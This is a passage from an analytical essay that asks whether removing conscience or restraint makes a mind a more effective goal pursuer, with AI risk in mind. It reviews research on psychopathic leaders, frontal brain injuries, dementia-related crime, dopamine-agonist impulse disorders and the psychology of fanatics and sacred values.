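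The link between psychopathy and leadership also depends on how people become leaders. *Motivation to Lead as Mediator of Relations Between the Dark Triad* cites a meta-analysis, apparently the same one, that linked psychopathy to the number of leadership positions people had held but not to their peers' ratings of them as informal leaders. In *Leader emergence and affective empathy*, a study of 96 people, the more psychopathic participants were less likely to emerge as leaders (a correlation of −0.25). It is presumably easier to impress an interview panel for an hour than the people you work with every day.

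Politicians have to impress strangers on a much larger scale. In *Fearless Dominance and the U.S. Presidency*, Lilienfeld, Waldman and colleagues (2012) estimated the psychopathic traits of the 42 US presidents up to George W. Bush, using personality ratings by 121 biographers and other experts. The experts described each president as he had been in the five years before taking office. Lilienfeld and colleagues then compared the estimates with historians' surveys of how well each president had done the job.

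In the main survey, boldness explained 3.6% of the variation in overall performance, 4.4% in handling crises and 6.4% in persuading the public. Theodore Roosevelt was the boldest president and William Howard Taft the least bold. Neither impulsive antisociality nor the cold, manipulative traits in Factor 1 were significantly linked to any of the ratings in that survey. But presidents high in impulsive antisociality were more likely to face impeachment resolutions in Congress and to tolerate unethical behaviour in their staff.

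Even the modest figures for boldness may be too high. The experts knew how each presidency had turned out, and knowing that a president had led the country through a war could have made them overestimate how daring he used to be. The link between boldness and overall performance was also no longer statistically significant after the researchers took account of openness to experience, a trait that includes curiosity and imagination.

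One comparison in the paper fits the popular picture better. The presidents scored about 0.74 standard deviations above ordinary people on the cold, manipulative traits and 0.42 above on boldness, but were almost exactly average on impulsive antisociality. Presidents who scored higher on the cold traits also won more landslides. This is what we would expect if callousness helps people win elections and poor impulse control doesn't. However, the presidents were rated by biographers, who may be harsher judges than the friends and relatives for whom the questionnaire was designed.

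### Successful psychopathy

Nerantzi limited her comparison with AI to "successful" psychopaths. Some psychologists use that term for psychopathic people who do well in life, and others use it for anyone with psychopathic traits who has stayed out of prison.

These people might differ from other psychopaths because they have a milder form of the same condition, or because they are bold without being especially impulsive. *An investigation of the relationship between psychopathy and greater gray matter density* discusses a third idea, that some psychopaths have a compensating strength that lets them override their antisocial impulses. If so, they would care no more about people than other psychopaths do, but would be much better at waiting.

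*“Successful” psychopaths learn to control their antisocial impulses* (Young, 2020) describes an early test of the compensation idea. Researchers asked American lawyers and psychologists whether they had ever known a successful person who fitted Hare's description of a psychopath. Those who had known one rated that person as more conscientious than the typical psychopath. We would expect this result if the compensation idea were right, but also if people assume that anyone successful must be disciplined.

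Emily Lasko and David Chester used better data, from 1,354 American teenagers who had committed serious offences. For seven years the teenagers regularly reported their own crimes and answered questions about how well they controlled their impulses and suppressed aggression. Lasko and Chester counted those who did not reoffend as successful. Teenagers who started out grandiose and manipulative gained self-control faster than the others, and this pattern was stronger in the successful group. It held when they changed the number of offences that counted as failure, or measured success by school enrolment instead.

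This supports the idea that psychopathic people do better when they acquire more self-control, but less strongly than it seems to. Anyone who starts with poor self-control has more room to improve, and PsyPost quotes the researchers as saying that even the successful psychopathic offenders ended up with less self-control than their more prosocial peers. The teenagers also reported both their crimes and their self-control themselves, so any who wanted to look reformed could have distorted both answers. Avoiding another offence is also a very low standard for success, and Medical Xpress (2020) reports that the researchers themselves did not consider these young people successful in any objective sense.

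Other research confirms that callous people don't always behave badly. *Stability Subtypes of Callous–Unemotional Traits and Conduct Disorder Symptoms and Their Correlates* describes a group of adolescents who stayed callous over time but had few conduct problems. They scored low on anxiety and rarely lashed out when provoked.

Age may move some psychopaths in the same direction. *Variations in Psychopathy Dimensions Among Incarcerated Individuals Convicted of Violent Offenses* found that older men in a Romanian prison sample had fewer impulsive and antisocial traits, and it cites earlier evidence that coldness changes less with age. But *Long-term stability of self-reported psychopathic traits in former at-risk adolescents*, which followed 203 young people from residential care for ten years, found that callousness declined along with the other psychopathic traits. If the Romanian pattern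 is typical, a psychopath may be closer to the popular picture at 50 than he was at 20.

### Why impulsiveness costs more than callousness helps

Callousness and disinhibition affect plans differently. Disinhibition does more harm the more steps a plan has. Suppose a plan takes 20 steps, and the planner has a 1% chance at each step of doing something rash enough to ruin it. The chance of finishing is 0.99^20, or about 82%. If the chance of a rash act is 5%, the chance of finishing falls to 36%. For a plan with only three steps, the figures are 97% and 86%, so someone with poor impulse control can be nearly as good as anyone else at a quick theft but far worse at building a career. The purpose of the plan matters little, since poor impulse control can ruin a medical degree as well as a pension fraud.

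A lack of concern for others matters only when the best way to reach a goal involves hurting someone. It can help a man sell a car with a hidden fault to a stranger, but it won't help him train for a marathon. It can become a disadvantage when he deals with the same people for years, because they learn what he is like. Babiak's executives seem to have been in this position, as they were rated well for presentation and very poorly for teamwork.

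The evidence that callousness helps people is weaker than this reasoning might suggest. In these studies, boldness is the trait most consistently linked to an advantage. In *Can Psychopathy Be Adaptive at Work?*, employees who described themselves as bold later rated their own job performance higher (a standardised effect of 0.32), although bold people might well overrate their performance. Observers can easily mistake boldness for callousness. A chief executive who closes a factory without seeming upset might be indifferent to the workers, or might care about them and be unusually calm.

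Psychopaths are poor evidence that a mind becomes more effective without a conscience, because most of those psychologists have studied also have less self-control than other people. That would hold them back regardless of how they felt about others.

### The psychopaths nobody studies

Someone who still believes that some psychopaths are ruthless and effective can object that researchers have studied the wrong people. Prison studies leave out everyone who was never caught. Lilienfeld and colleagues point out that, until recently, most of the few studies of "successful" psychopaths looked at people who had committed few offences or escaped detection, which doesn't show that they had achieved anything.

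A different problem with corporate studies is that companies rarely let psychologists in, so researchers have had to use whatever measures they could get. One study described in The Psychologist compared a small group of executives with psychiatric patients and offenders, using scales designed to measure other traits, such as narcissism. Babiak had a proper psychopathy checklist and spent up to two years gathering information on some of his subjects, but he alone scored them, and Lilienfeld and colleagues called his results preliminary because he already knew so much else about them.

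Studying only people who already have good jobs can also create a misleading pattern. Imagine that half of all applicants are charming, half are competent, and the two traits are unrelated. A company hires anyone who has at least one of them. Everyone it hires without charm must be competent, but only half of the charming recruits are. A psychologist who studied only the employees would conclude that charming people tend to be less competent, even though this wasn't true of the applicants. If psychopaths get through interviews on charm, the poor results of psychopathic executives and fund managers may be partly due to this effect.

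The hardest version of the objection to answer is that a very able psychopath would not show up in any sample, because he would behave well in front of psychologists, answer questionnaires like a decent person and hide his crimes. Researchers can't rule this out, but it isn't evidence for the popular picture either, since they would see the same thing whether there were a million such people or none.

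There is also some indirect evidence against a large benefit from callousness. If callousness helped a great deal, people slightly more callous than average should do slightly better than average, but the community survey found no sign of this for income. Callousness may help only when combined with high intelligence and excellent self-control, in which case an average over thousands of ordinary people would hide the benefit. A researcher could test this by checking whether the link between callousness and success is stronger among more intelligent and disciplined people.

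One good example of a hidden psychopath would be enough to show that a callous person can also be patient and competent, and Babiak's vice-presidents come fairly close. We would also need to know about equally able and callous people who failed, and kind people who succeeded, to show that callousness makes capable people more effective.

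## What happens when injury or medication removes a brake?

The removal inference is hard to test on psychopaths, because nobody knows what they would have been like with the missing brake. Many were already callous or reckless as children, so their habits and ambitions developed without it. Adults who have a brain injury or start a new drug are a better test, because relatives and doctors can compare their behavior before and after.

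If brakes only hold back goals a person already has, someone who loses a brake should keep the same goals and pursue them harder. An honest accountant who wanted to become a partner in her firm would still want that, but would now lie to get it.

### A man who could no longer run his life

The best-documented case is a patient called EVR, whom Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described in 1985. According to *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?*, he was a happily married father of two and a leader in his community. When he was 35, surgeons removed a brain tumour. The operation damaged both sides of his ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes.

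Schneider and Koenigs (2017) report in *Human lesion studies of ventromedial prefrontal cortex* that EVR then became so unreliable and disorganised that he lost his job. He started an ill-advised business and went bankrupt. His marriage ended, he soon began a short-lived relationship with a disreputable partner, and he eventually had to move in with his parents. Yet he did as well as other people, or better, on almost every standard test of intelligence, language, attention and planning.

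Eslinger and Damasio called EVR's condition "acquired sociopathy", but he was nothing like the ruthless accountant. He lost the ability to pursue his old ambitions, rather than pursuing them with fewer scruples, and he probably harmed himself most.

Psychologists later designed tests that were more like real life. In the Iowa Gambling Task, people choose cards from four decks, and each card wins or loses money. Two decks lose money in the long run, but the results vary too much for anyone to keep an exact tally. Healthy people gradually learn to avoid the bad decks, and start to sweat slightly before they reach for one. Patients with vmPFC damage keep choosing from the bad decks and don't sweat beforehand, a little like the psychopathic prisoners who kept turning over cards while they lost.

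Schneider and Koenigs review many other problems with planning. When asked to search for an apartment, patients with this kind of damage took longer than healthy people and found fewer workable options. They also struggled to make a realistic plan for saving money. The events they imagined in their own future were closer to the present, and they gave up more of a reward to get it sooner.

People with vmPFC damage are more likely than others to have circular preferences, such as preferring X to Y and Y to Z, but Z to X. In another experiment, they kept choosing foods they were already full of, so they had apparently lost satiation as a brake. Losing that brake might make someone with a stable goal formidable, but a person with circular preferences has no stable goal to pursue.

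EVR's case may exaggerate the effects of frontal injuries, because doctors are more likely to write up dramatic cases. *E.L., a modern-day Phineas Gage* describes a man whose injury closely resembled that of Gage, the patient whose personality changed after an iron bar went through his skull in 1848. Over eight years of testing, E.L. showed no disinhibition and no decline in his work or social life. His injury was on only one side of his brain, and the rest seems to have compensated.

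PG, a woman who lost much of both frontal lobes to a herpes infection of the brain, is at the other extreme. In *Spared and impaired cognitive abilities after bilateral frontal damage*, Brazzelli, Colombo and colleagues report that she was impulsive at some times and apathetic at others. She did nothing on her own initiative except eat and play games. The infection had also damaged parts of her temporal lobes, so we can't attribute all of this to the frontal damage.

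### Two people injured as babies

EVR had spent 35 years learning how to behave before his operation, and afterwards he still knew what other people expected of him. An AI that never had a conscience might be more like someone who lost the same part of the brain before learning those expectations.

*The Psychosocial Impact of Neurobehavioral Disability* discusses two such people, whom Steven Anderson and colleagues studied in the 1990s. A vehicle ran over one of them when she was 15 months old, and surgeons removed a frontal tumour from the other when he was three months old. Both had normal intelligence and grew up in stable homes with well-adjusted siblings.

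They were 20 and 23 when the researchers met them. The woman had stolen from her family, lied constantly, attacked other people and put her own baby at risk. The man had run up large debts, sometimes assaulted people and did nothing for the child he had fathered. Neither expressed any guilt. Adults with similar injuries can usually explain what the right thing to do would be, but these two reasoned about moral problems as a ten-year-old might, mostly in terms of how to avoid punishment.

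These two were much more like psychopaths than EVR was, and more dangerous to the people around them, but no better at getting what they wanted. Neither could hold a job or make a realistic plan, and both depended on their parents for money. Their violence was impulsive, and they covered up their misdeeds so clumsily that the researchers compared them to children.

Neither of these two people found another way to plan, although they had about twenty years to do so, starting at an age when the brain often compensates well for damage to its language areas. This counts against the explanation that EVR couldn't plan because his adult brain had come to rely on a region that it suddenly lost, and that someone who grew up without the region would have compensated. The evidence comes from only two people, however, and their injuries were not identical.

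### Cold judgement and hot temper

Some evidence does suggest that vmPFC damage makes people more coldly calculating. In *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007) gave 50 hypothetical scenarios to six patients with damage to this region on both sides of the brain, and compared their responses with those of 12 patients who had other brain injuries and 12 healthy people. Five of the six had severely reduced empathy, embarrassment and guilt, and the sixth had milder problems, but their intelligence was mostly intact.

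The groups gave similar answers in scenarios with no moral element and in impersonal dilemmas, like the trolley switch, but differed in the 21 personal dilemmas, like the push from the bridge. The odds that a vmPFC patient would agree to the harmful act were 2.8 times those of a healthy person and 3.3 times those of a patient with a different injury.

The whole difference came from 13 hard cases, such as smothering your baby to save a group of people. In the other eight cases, such as abandoning your baby because you don't want the burden of looking after it, nearly everybody in the comparison groups said no. All six vmPFC patients said no to all eight.

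A purely selfish person with no feelings for the child might well abandon it. Koenigs and colleagues suggest that the patients still knew the ordinary moral rules, including those against hurting people and in favour of saving as many as possible. When these rules conflicted, the patients felt no strong emotion that would stop them from choosing to save more people. If so, losing social emotion made them more willing to sacrifice one person for several others, which is disturbing but different from being ruthless for their own benefit.

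They were also answering questions on a screen. *The role of social cognition in decision making* contrasts this result with the ultimatum game, which uses real money. One player proposes how to divide a sum, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. A player who only wanted money would accept any offer above zero from a stranger. The vmPFC patients rejected unfair offers more often than other people.

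Koenigs and colleagues attribute these refusals to poorly controlled anger. The injury had weakened the patients' compassion but left them quick to lose their temper when provoked. Their anger cost them money in the game, so here too the injury made them worse at getting something most people want.

### Crime in dementia

Frontotemporal dementia gradually destroys the frontal and temporal lobes, often in middle age. The behavioural variant changes a person's conduct before it affects their memory much. The semantic variant mainly impairs language and knowledge of what things are, but can also cause disinhibition. Alzheimer's disease is a useful comparison because it is also a dementia but usually begins in brain areas more important for memory.

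Liljegren, Naasan and colleagues (2015), in *Criminal Behavior in Frontotemporal Dementia and Alzheimer Disease*, searched the records of 2,397 patients at a Californian clinic for criminal behaviour that began during the illness. They found such behaviour in 37.4% of the 171 patients with the behavioural variant of frontotemporal dementia, 27.0% of the 89 with the semantic variant and 20% of the 30 with Huntington's disease, compared with 7.7% of the 545 with Alzheimer's. In 14% of the behavioural-variant patients, it was one of the first signs of the illness.

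The study counted indecent behaviour as crime if it could have led to legal trouble, even if it didn't. About 20% of the behavioural-variant patients had been reported to the police, and 6.4% had been violent or threatened violence. Some patients could say that what they had done was wrong, as many psychopaths can.

The crimes that Liljegren and colleagues describe are more revealing than the rates. One woman kept visiting a stranger's property after being warned that she would be prosecuted. She also liked to empty bags of rubbish out of a moving car and watch the pieces bounce on the road. A man became obsessed with asking strangers for their phone numbers. A woman with the semantic variant stole sweets, frozen dinners and loose change from unlocked cars, and brought plastic bags into shops to carry what she intended to steal. None of the other cases they describe involved as much planning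 as bringing those bags.

*Criminal minds in dementia* (Schroeter, Žuvela and Szabo, 2025) pooled 14 studies and found a similar pattern, with a higher average rate of offending, over 50%, in the behavioural variant. Most offences were minor, and most offenders with frontotemporal dementia had no earlier criminal record. In Finland, people with frontotemporal dementia committed more crimes than the general population in the four years before diagnosis, but not afterwards.

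That decline may be due to external brakes, such as relatives who take away the car keys. It may also be due to the disease itself. *Neurodegenerative Disorders in Criminal Offending and Cognitive Decline Among Aging Inmates* notes that people with late-stage Alzheimer's often become incapable of coordinated crime.

Character might still affect what people do after they lose restraint. *Criminal Trajectories Across the Dementia Timeline*, a Finnish study of police and medical registers, found that patients with frontotemporal dementia who had offended before diagnosis committed crimes about four times as often afterwards as those who had not. But the disease often begins years before diagnosis, so some of the earlier crimes may already have been symptoms.

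### Drugs that create an appetite

Parkinson's disease kills cells that produce dopamine, a chemical the brain uses to control movement and respond to rewards. Many patients take dopamine agonists, drugs that imitate dopamine. These help with movement, but some patients who were never reckless before start to gamble away their savings.

The DOMINION study measured how common this is. According to NEJM Clinician's *More data on dopamine agonist–associated impulse control disorders*, researchers interviewed 3,090 patients selected at random from those attending clinics in the United States and Canada, with support from a drug manufacturer. MDedge, a medical news service, reported that 17% of patients on the drugs had at least one impulse-control disorder, compared with 7% of the others. The researchers asked about four behaviours:

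| Behaviour | Taking a dopamine agonist | Not taking one |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsive buying | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Binge eating | 5.6% | 1.7% |
| Compulsive sexual behaviour | 4.4% | 1.7% |
| Pathological gambling | 3.5% | 1.6% |

DOMINION compared different people at a single point in time, so patients who got the drugs might have differed from the rest in other ways. Binck, Pauly and colleagues (2020), in *Contributing Factors and Evolution of Impulse Control Disorder*, found nearly the same gap in Luxembourg (15.4% against 6.9%). They then followed 156 patients for two years, and impulse control disorder became more common among those taking the drugs.

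A French team led by Jean-Christophe Corvol also looked at what happened after patients stopped taking the drugs. MDedge's *Neurologists may miss the boat on impulse control disorders* reports that about 45% of the 411 patients developed an impulse control problem within five years. The risk rose with the dose and the length of treatment, and the symptoms gradually went away after patients stopped the drugs. Brain injuries don't allow this comparison because the lost tissue can't be restored.

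The 45% figure includes mild cases. In *Impulse control disorders in Parkinson disease and RBD*, which began with 921 patients, between 21% and 25% screened positive at each visit. When the researchers interviewed these people, only 10% met the formal criteria for a disorder, and another 33% had milder symptoms. About a quarter of the milder cases later got worse.

Patients also develop compulsive behaviors that DOMINION did not cover. *The Parkinson's Real-World Impact Assessment (PRISM) Study*, a European survey, found that 14.7% of people with Parkinson's had an excessive devotion to a hobby and 9.4% took their Parkinson's medication compulsively. A patient who sorts a stamp collection every night is persistent and hard to distract, so he resembles a single-minded goal pursuer more than a binge eater does. But his obsession is new, whereas the removal inference predicts that people will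 pursue their old goals harder.

These drugs might make certain rewards much more attractive rather than remove a brake, so that a patient with normal self-control faces unusually strong temptation. Marín-Lahoz, Pagonabarraga and colleagues (2018), in *Parkinson's Disease*, conclude that impulsivity makes impulse control disorders more severe but does not cause them. *Non-motor symptom burden in patients with Parkinson’s disease with impulse control disorders* reports that patients with these disorders were more likely to have had an impulsive personality before they fell ill, which suggests a larger role for impulsivity.

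If Marín-Lahoz and colleagues are right, the drugs affect the brain's reward function more than its restraint. The patient still has other wants, but one becomes so strong that it outweighs the rest. This would make Parkinson's patients weaker evidence about a mind without brakes, but better evidence about the effects of a distorted reward function.

### Does the brain use the same tissue for restraint and planning?

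People who lose restraint through injury or medication mostly become impulsive and short-sighted, or develop one excessive appetite. They rarely, if ever, become patient schemers. An optimist might conclude that goal pursuit needs restraint, and that an unrestrained AI would be as bad at pursuing goals as the patient EVR.

Poor impulse control would disrupt an AI's long-term plans, as it does a person's. But EVR lost more than impulse control, possibly because of how the human brain works.

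If a man who could steal from his employer holds back out of concern for her, he is responding to distress she doesn't feel yet. If he saves for retirement, he is responding to the prospect of a comfortable old age decades away. In both cases, something he only imagines has to outweigh something in front of him. Antoine Bechara and Antonio Damasio proposed that the vmPFC is essential for emotional reactions to *anticipated* events, and less so for reactions to current ones. If they are right, damage there weakens the influence of both anticipated guilt and anticipated success.

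This would explain why patients don't sweat before choosing a bad deck, why they want rewards sooner and why they feel less guilt. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* similarly concludes from research on moral decisions that these patients cannot foresee the impact of their actions and respond to it emotionally. They also tend to judge an action by its outcome and neglect what the person intended.

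*A neuroanatomical and cognitive model of impaired social behaviour in frontotemporal dementia* describes patients with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, which overlaps with the vmPFC. These patients still know the social rules, but have trouble changing their behaviour when a choice that used to be rewarded starts to lose. Those who do worse on tests of this ability tend to be more disinhibited in daily life.

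Alternatively, restraint and planning might depend on separate but neighbouring tissue. Tumours and burst blood vessels can cross the boundaries between brain regions, so a large injury could destroy both. Research on regret gives this idea some support. In one study, patients with vmPFC damage felt less regret after a bad gamble, but in a later study, patients with vmPFC damage felt a normal amount. Schneider and Koenigs suggest that the first group's injuries extended sideways into the lateral orbitofrontal cortex. In the later study, people with damage to that area did have trouble feeling regret.

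The brain keeps some parts of goal pursuit separate. A study of 344 patients linked poor results on the Iowa Gambling Task most strongly to vmPFC damage, and linked problems with executive functions, such as switching between rules, to damage elsewhere in the frontal lobes. EVR could still solve a planning problem on paper, but he seems to have lost the ability to give the right weight to outcomes in his own life.

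*Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making* (McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2016) reports that people with damage to the hippocampus, a region needed for memory and for imagining detailed scenes, were less willing than healthy people to harm one person to save several. They also became more emotionally aroused during the task. So people can lose an ability useful for planning and keep their reluctance to hurt others. The removal inference requires the opposite case, in which people lose that reluctance but can still plan.

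Suppose a software agent rates a plan by adding up γ^*t* × (*G* − *wH*) over every month *t*. In each month, *G* is the progress the plan makes towards the agent's goal and *H* is the harm it does to other people. *w* is the weight the agent gives that harm, and γ is the weight it gives the future. An outcome five years away keeps about 55% of its value if γ is 0.99, but only about 0.2% if γ is 0.9.

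EVR behaved as if his *w* and γ had both fallen. A programmer could set *w* to zero and leave γ at 0.99, which would make the agent callous and patient, and EVR's case is not evidence that such an agent would fail. Most current AI systems learn from examples and have no such labelled settings, so their training might tie concern for others to planning, as the human brain may do, though there is no general reason why it must.

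A patient who lost all concern for other people but kept his job, his savings and his patience would show that human brains can also separate concern for others from self-control. None of the patients described here fits this pattern. The closest cases are still Babiak's psychopathic vice-presidents, but nobody knows what they were like earlier in life.

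## How do fanatics pursue a cause without lacking a conscience?

Patients like EVR lost their restraint and their ability to plan at the same time, so they never became ruthless in the way the removal inference predicts. Fanatics come closer to that prediction. Some work towards one goal for decades and do terrible things for it, yet many of them are loyal to their friends, willing to die for them and anxious to do what is right.

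*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* expands on the worry that David Althaus raised in his shorter notes. It describes fanatics as people who are absolutely certain of their beliefs, divide humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and will use any means to win. It estimates that fanatics have caused about 174 million deaths since 1800, or 69% of all deaths from mass violence. These figures depend on many debatable decisions about what drove each war or massacre, but even a much lower share could still be very large.

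Fanatics differ from psychopaths most clearly in what they will give up. Psychopaths mostly serve themselves, whereas a suicide bomber gives up his life, which self-interest can't explain unless he expects a reward after death. But *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* claims that the leaders of fanatical movements almost always have strong psychopathic, narcissistic or similar traits, while their followers are often ordinary people looking for meaning and certainty.

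### Are terrorists mentally ill?

In the 1970s, some researchers thought terrorists were psychopaths or had other personality disorders. *Are radicalization and terrorism associated with psychiatric disorders?* (Trimbur, Amad and colleagues, 2021) points out that the critics who later rejected this idea didn't have much evidence either.

Sarma, Carthy and Cox (2022), in *Mental disorder, psychological problems and terrorist behaviour*, combined 73 samples totalling 13,648 people. In the 18 samples that recorded diagnoses, 17.4% of the terrorists had been diagnosed with a mental disorder at some point in their lives, compared with an estimated 29% of the general population. *Systematic Review of Mental Health Problems and Violent Extremism* reports rates from 0% to 57% in different samples, and 14.4% across those that counted only confirmed diagnoses.

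The studies may undercount mental illness among terrorists, so they don't show that terrorists are healthier than everyone else. Many relied on news reports and court records, which often leave out a person's medical history. Sarma and colleagues also divided the number of known cases by the whole sample, including people whose mental health nobody had recorded, which counted those people as healthy.

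*Psychopathology of Young Terrorist Offenders, and the Interaction With Ideology and Grievances* suggests how much this could matter. Psychiatrists or psychologists had assessed roughly two-thirds of the offenders, and about half of those assessed had a mental disorder. Even if none of the others had one, about a third of the whole group would. That is nearly twice the pooled figure, but not far from the estimate for the general population.

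We can't conclude much about psychopathy from any of this, because it isn't an official diagnosis and these counts can easily miss it. The few studies of psychopathic or antisocial traits also don't all suggest that terrorists are normal. Trimbur and colleagues describe one in which Israeli and Palestinian terrorists both had more psychopathic traits than non-terrorists from their own societies, though they were also more paranoid and depressive. Another study linked antisocial personality disorder to extremist opinions in the general population.

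In a study of 29 Palestinian terrorists, the would-be suicide bombers had more anxious and dependent traits, while the organisers had more of the dramatic, impulsive traits that psychiatrists group with antisocial personality. The sample is too small to prove anything, but the pattern makes sense, because it is easier to send other people to their deaths if you don't care about them, and a timid recruit may find it hard to say no.

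Armed groups probably select their members too. In research that Trimbur and colleagues review, 31.9% of 119 terrorists who acted alone had a history of mental illness or personality disorder, compared with 3.4% of those in groups. The gap may arise partly because journalists look harder for signs of illness in someone who acted alone. But a group that has to keep secrets and carry out plans also has good reason to turn away erratic people. *Psychopathology in Dutch women with terrorist behaviours* notes that mental illness may sometimes protect people from getting involved. If groups screen recruits, they would reject most impulsive psychopaths of the kind often found in prison, but a callous person with good self-control could still get in.

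So psychopathy may help explain some terrorists, especially organisers, but a person can become a terrorist without it. This applies mainly to men, because researchers have paid far less attention to women, as Rakhshandehroo, Duits and colleagues (2023) note in *Psychopathology in female offenders of terrorism and violent extremism*.

It also doesn't follow that anyone could become a terrorist in the right circumstances. Obaidi and Kunst (2025) argue in *Individual Differences and Violent Extremism* that researchers have underrated personality, and they review evidence on traits such as sensation-seeking. They also discuss motivational imbalance, the central idea in a theory that tries to explain why people with ordinary needs do extreme things.

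### One need crowds out the others

Most people have several basic needs, and each rules out some ways of meeting the others. A man who wants admiration could get it by joining a militia, but he also wants to stay alive and see his children grow up, so he coaches a football team instead. *On the psychology of extremism* (Kruglanski, Szumowska and colleagues, 2021) calls this balance moderation and explains extremism as a breakdown of that balance.

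First, one need becomes dominant. In *Violent Radicalism and the Psychology of Prepossession*, Arie Kruglanski argues that in violent extremism this is the need for significance, the desire to matter and to be respected by others and by oneself. Humiliation might trigger this need. The dominant need then suppresses the others, so a person thinks less about his safety and his children. Finally, he becomes willing to use methods that those other needs had ruled out, such as joining a militia, though he may be no more aggressive than before.

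To use invented numbers, suppose that a legal protest is worth 3 points to him in significance and has no drawbacks. A bombing is worth 5, but he has to subtract 10 for danger, separation from his family and pity for the victims. If he gives these drawbacks their full weight, the protest scores 3 and the bombing −5. If he gives them a tenth of their weight, the bombing scores 4, which is more than the protest.

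He would make the same choice if the costs kept their full weight and significance became ten times as important to him, since the scores would then be 30 and 40. We therefore can't tell from his behaviour whether he has lost an inhibition or acquired an overwhelming desire. The same problem came up with the Parkinson's patients who developed a compulsion to gamble.

Laboratory research on *goal shielding* suggests that people do suppress competing goals. In 2002 James Shah, Ron Friedman and Kruglanski flashed a word for one of a person's goals on a screen, too briefly to be noticed, and then timed how quickly the person recognised words for other goals. People were slower after seeing the first goal, especially if they were strongly committed to it. However, a delay of a fraction of a second in a computer task is only weak evidence that commitment to a cause can make a father forget about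 his children.

Goal shielding resembles the narrow attention that Newman's theory attributes to psychopaths. But a psychopath may overlook his losses during a card game, while a zealot can neglect the rest of his life for years. Kruglanski says this kind of imbalance is usually brief in other animals. He thinks it lasts in human extremists because they have a story that connects violence with significance, and friends and relatives who believe the story and honour those who act on it.

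*Extremism and extreme personality* (Szumowska, Kruglanski and Kopetz) adds that some people are more prone to imbalance than others, whatever their cause. *The Call of the Wild* (Kruglanski, Szumowska and Kopetz, 2021) applies the same mechanism to admirable extremes as well as violent ones, and ISSEP's *Living on the Edge* applies it to Nobel laureates. The mechanism would presumably also apply to an entrepreneur with an obsessive passion for her company.

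This breadth makes the theory hard to use for prediction. If the same imbalance can produce a terrorist and a great chemist, it can't explain why only one of them kills people. The explanation has to come from the story and the friends, whose influence depends on the person still caring a great deal about what other people think.

### Offers that make things worse

According to the theory, the dominant need overrides other wants, so bribing a zealot should be difficult. Research on sacred values, which their holders refuse to trade for money or any other material benefit, suggests that offering a bribe can even be counterproductive.

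In 2007 Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and colleagues published experiments with Jewish settlers in the occupied territories and with Palestinian refugees and students. Participants considered a hypothetical peace deal in which their own side gave up something important, such as land or the right of refugees to return. Some saw a version that added a material benefit, such as money, while others saw one in which the opposing side also made a painful symbolic concession.

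Among people who regarded the issue as sacred, the added benefit increased anger and support for violence. The symbolic concession, which had no cash value, reduced both. People who cared about the same issue without regarding it as sacred became less opposed to the deal when it included the added benefit.

This is an odd way for a single-minded goal pursuer to behave. Someone who cares only about the land loses nothing when the other side adds money, since he could throw the money away. He might want a reputation for refusing bribes, but the simpler explanation is that the offer insulted him by implying that his loyalty had a price. If so, people with sacred values are not much like the consequentialist agents that worry AI pessimists, which would no more take offence at an offer than a chess program would.

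The deals were hypothetical, and supporting violence in a survey is much easier than committing it. Ángel Gómez and colleagues (2017) came closer to studying real sacrifice by interviewing fighters near the front line in Iraq. Some were fighting against Islamic State (ISIS), the jihadist group that had seized large parts of Iraq and Syria, and others were captured ISIS members. The fighters most ready to make costly sacrifices held a sacred value they would put before their families, and believed that their own side was spiritually stronger than the enemy.

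The interviews covered only a small number of fighters, who described their own devotion, and people in a war have good reason to exaggerate that. The researchers got similar results from much larger online surveys in Spain, but these measured only what people said they would do.

Nafees Hamid and colleagues (2019) scanned the brains of a small group of Pakistani men in Barcelona who supported a militant group associated with al-Qaeda. The men rated how willing they were to fight and die for various values. When the value was sacred, the men showed less activity in several brain regions that earlier research had linked to weighing downsides, including part of the prefrontal cortex.

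This might mean that they had stopped thinking about consequences, or that they had made up their minds long ago. Most parents could say at once that they wouldn't sell their child, and nobody would conclude that they were bad at weighing consequences.

In the second half of the experiment, the men saw ratings that supposedly came from their peers, some of which conflicted with their own. An overlapping part of the prefrontal cortex became active when they saw these disagreements, and more so in the men whom their peers influenced most. The researchers took this as a sign that people can become more flexible about sacred values. The group was too small and too narrow, all men in one city, to show how often that happens. But if the result is right, at least some supporters of a violent cause still respond to other people's opinions, as long as those people are on their own side.

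### Conviction and fanaticism

Holding something sacred isn't enough to make someone a fanatic, since every good parent does it. On the philosopher Paul Katsafanas's account, a fanatic also needs the sacred value to hold his sense of himself together, feels threatened when other people don't accept it, and identifies with a group that does. This would explain why a monk might leave unbelievers alone while a fanatic with equally firm beliefs can't.

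Another philosopher, Quassim Cassam, puts more weight on how fanatics treat other people. He thinks they have unjustified contempt for other people's ideals and interests and are willing to trample on both in pursuit of their own warped ideals. On this view, nobody can be a fanatic for a good cause. Kruglanski, however, would count someone with a good cause as extreme if the cause crowded out everything else in his life.

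Contempt for opponents is a better predictor of what someone will do than a warped ideal is. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* gives Martin Luther King as an example of strong conviction without fanaticism, since he was open to evidence, looked for allies of other races and opposed violence. King was willing to give up a great deal for his cause, but he still believed he had obligations to his opponents.

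### Would a fanatic change his mind?

Some people hope humanity will go through a *long reflection*, a period of careful thought about its values before it does anything irreversible. A related proposal is to build AI that does what its user would want if he knew more, thought longer and were more like the person he wishes he were. Both plans depend on reflection making people's values better.

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* gives reasons for Althaus's suspicion that many fanatics would be an exception. Someone who believes in divine revelation doesn't think further learning could improve on it, and he probably wishes he were even more devout. Changing his mind would also be agonising, since he would have to accept that his life's work was a series of pointless atrocities. Some fanatics would rather change the world to fit their beliefs. Yigal Amir assassinated the Israeli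 prime minister Yitzhak Rabin in 1995, apparently in part to make predictions in the Torah come true.

A milder reluctance to give up beliefs in the face of contrary evidence is common among people who aren't fanatics. In the World Values Survey, 30% of Americans said they would keep their religious beliefs if science contradicted them.

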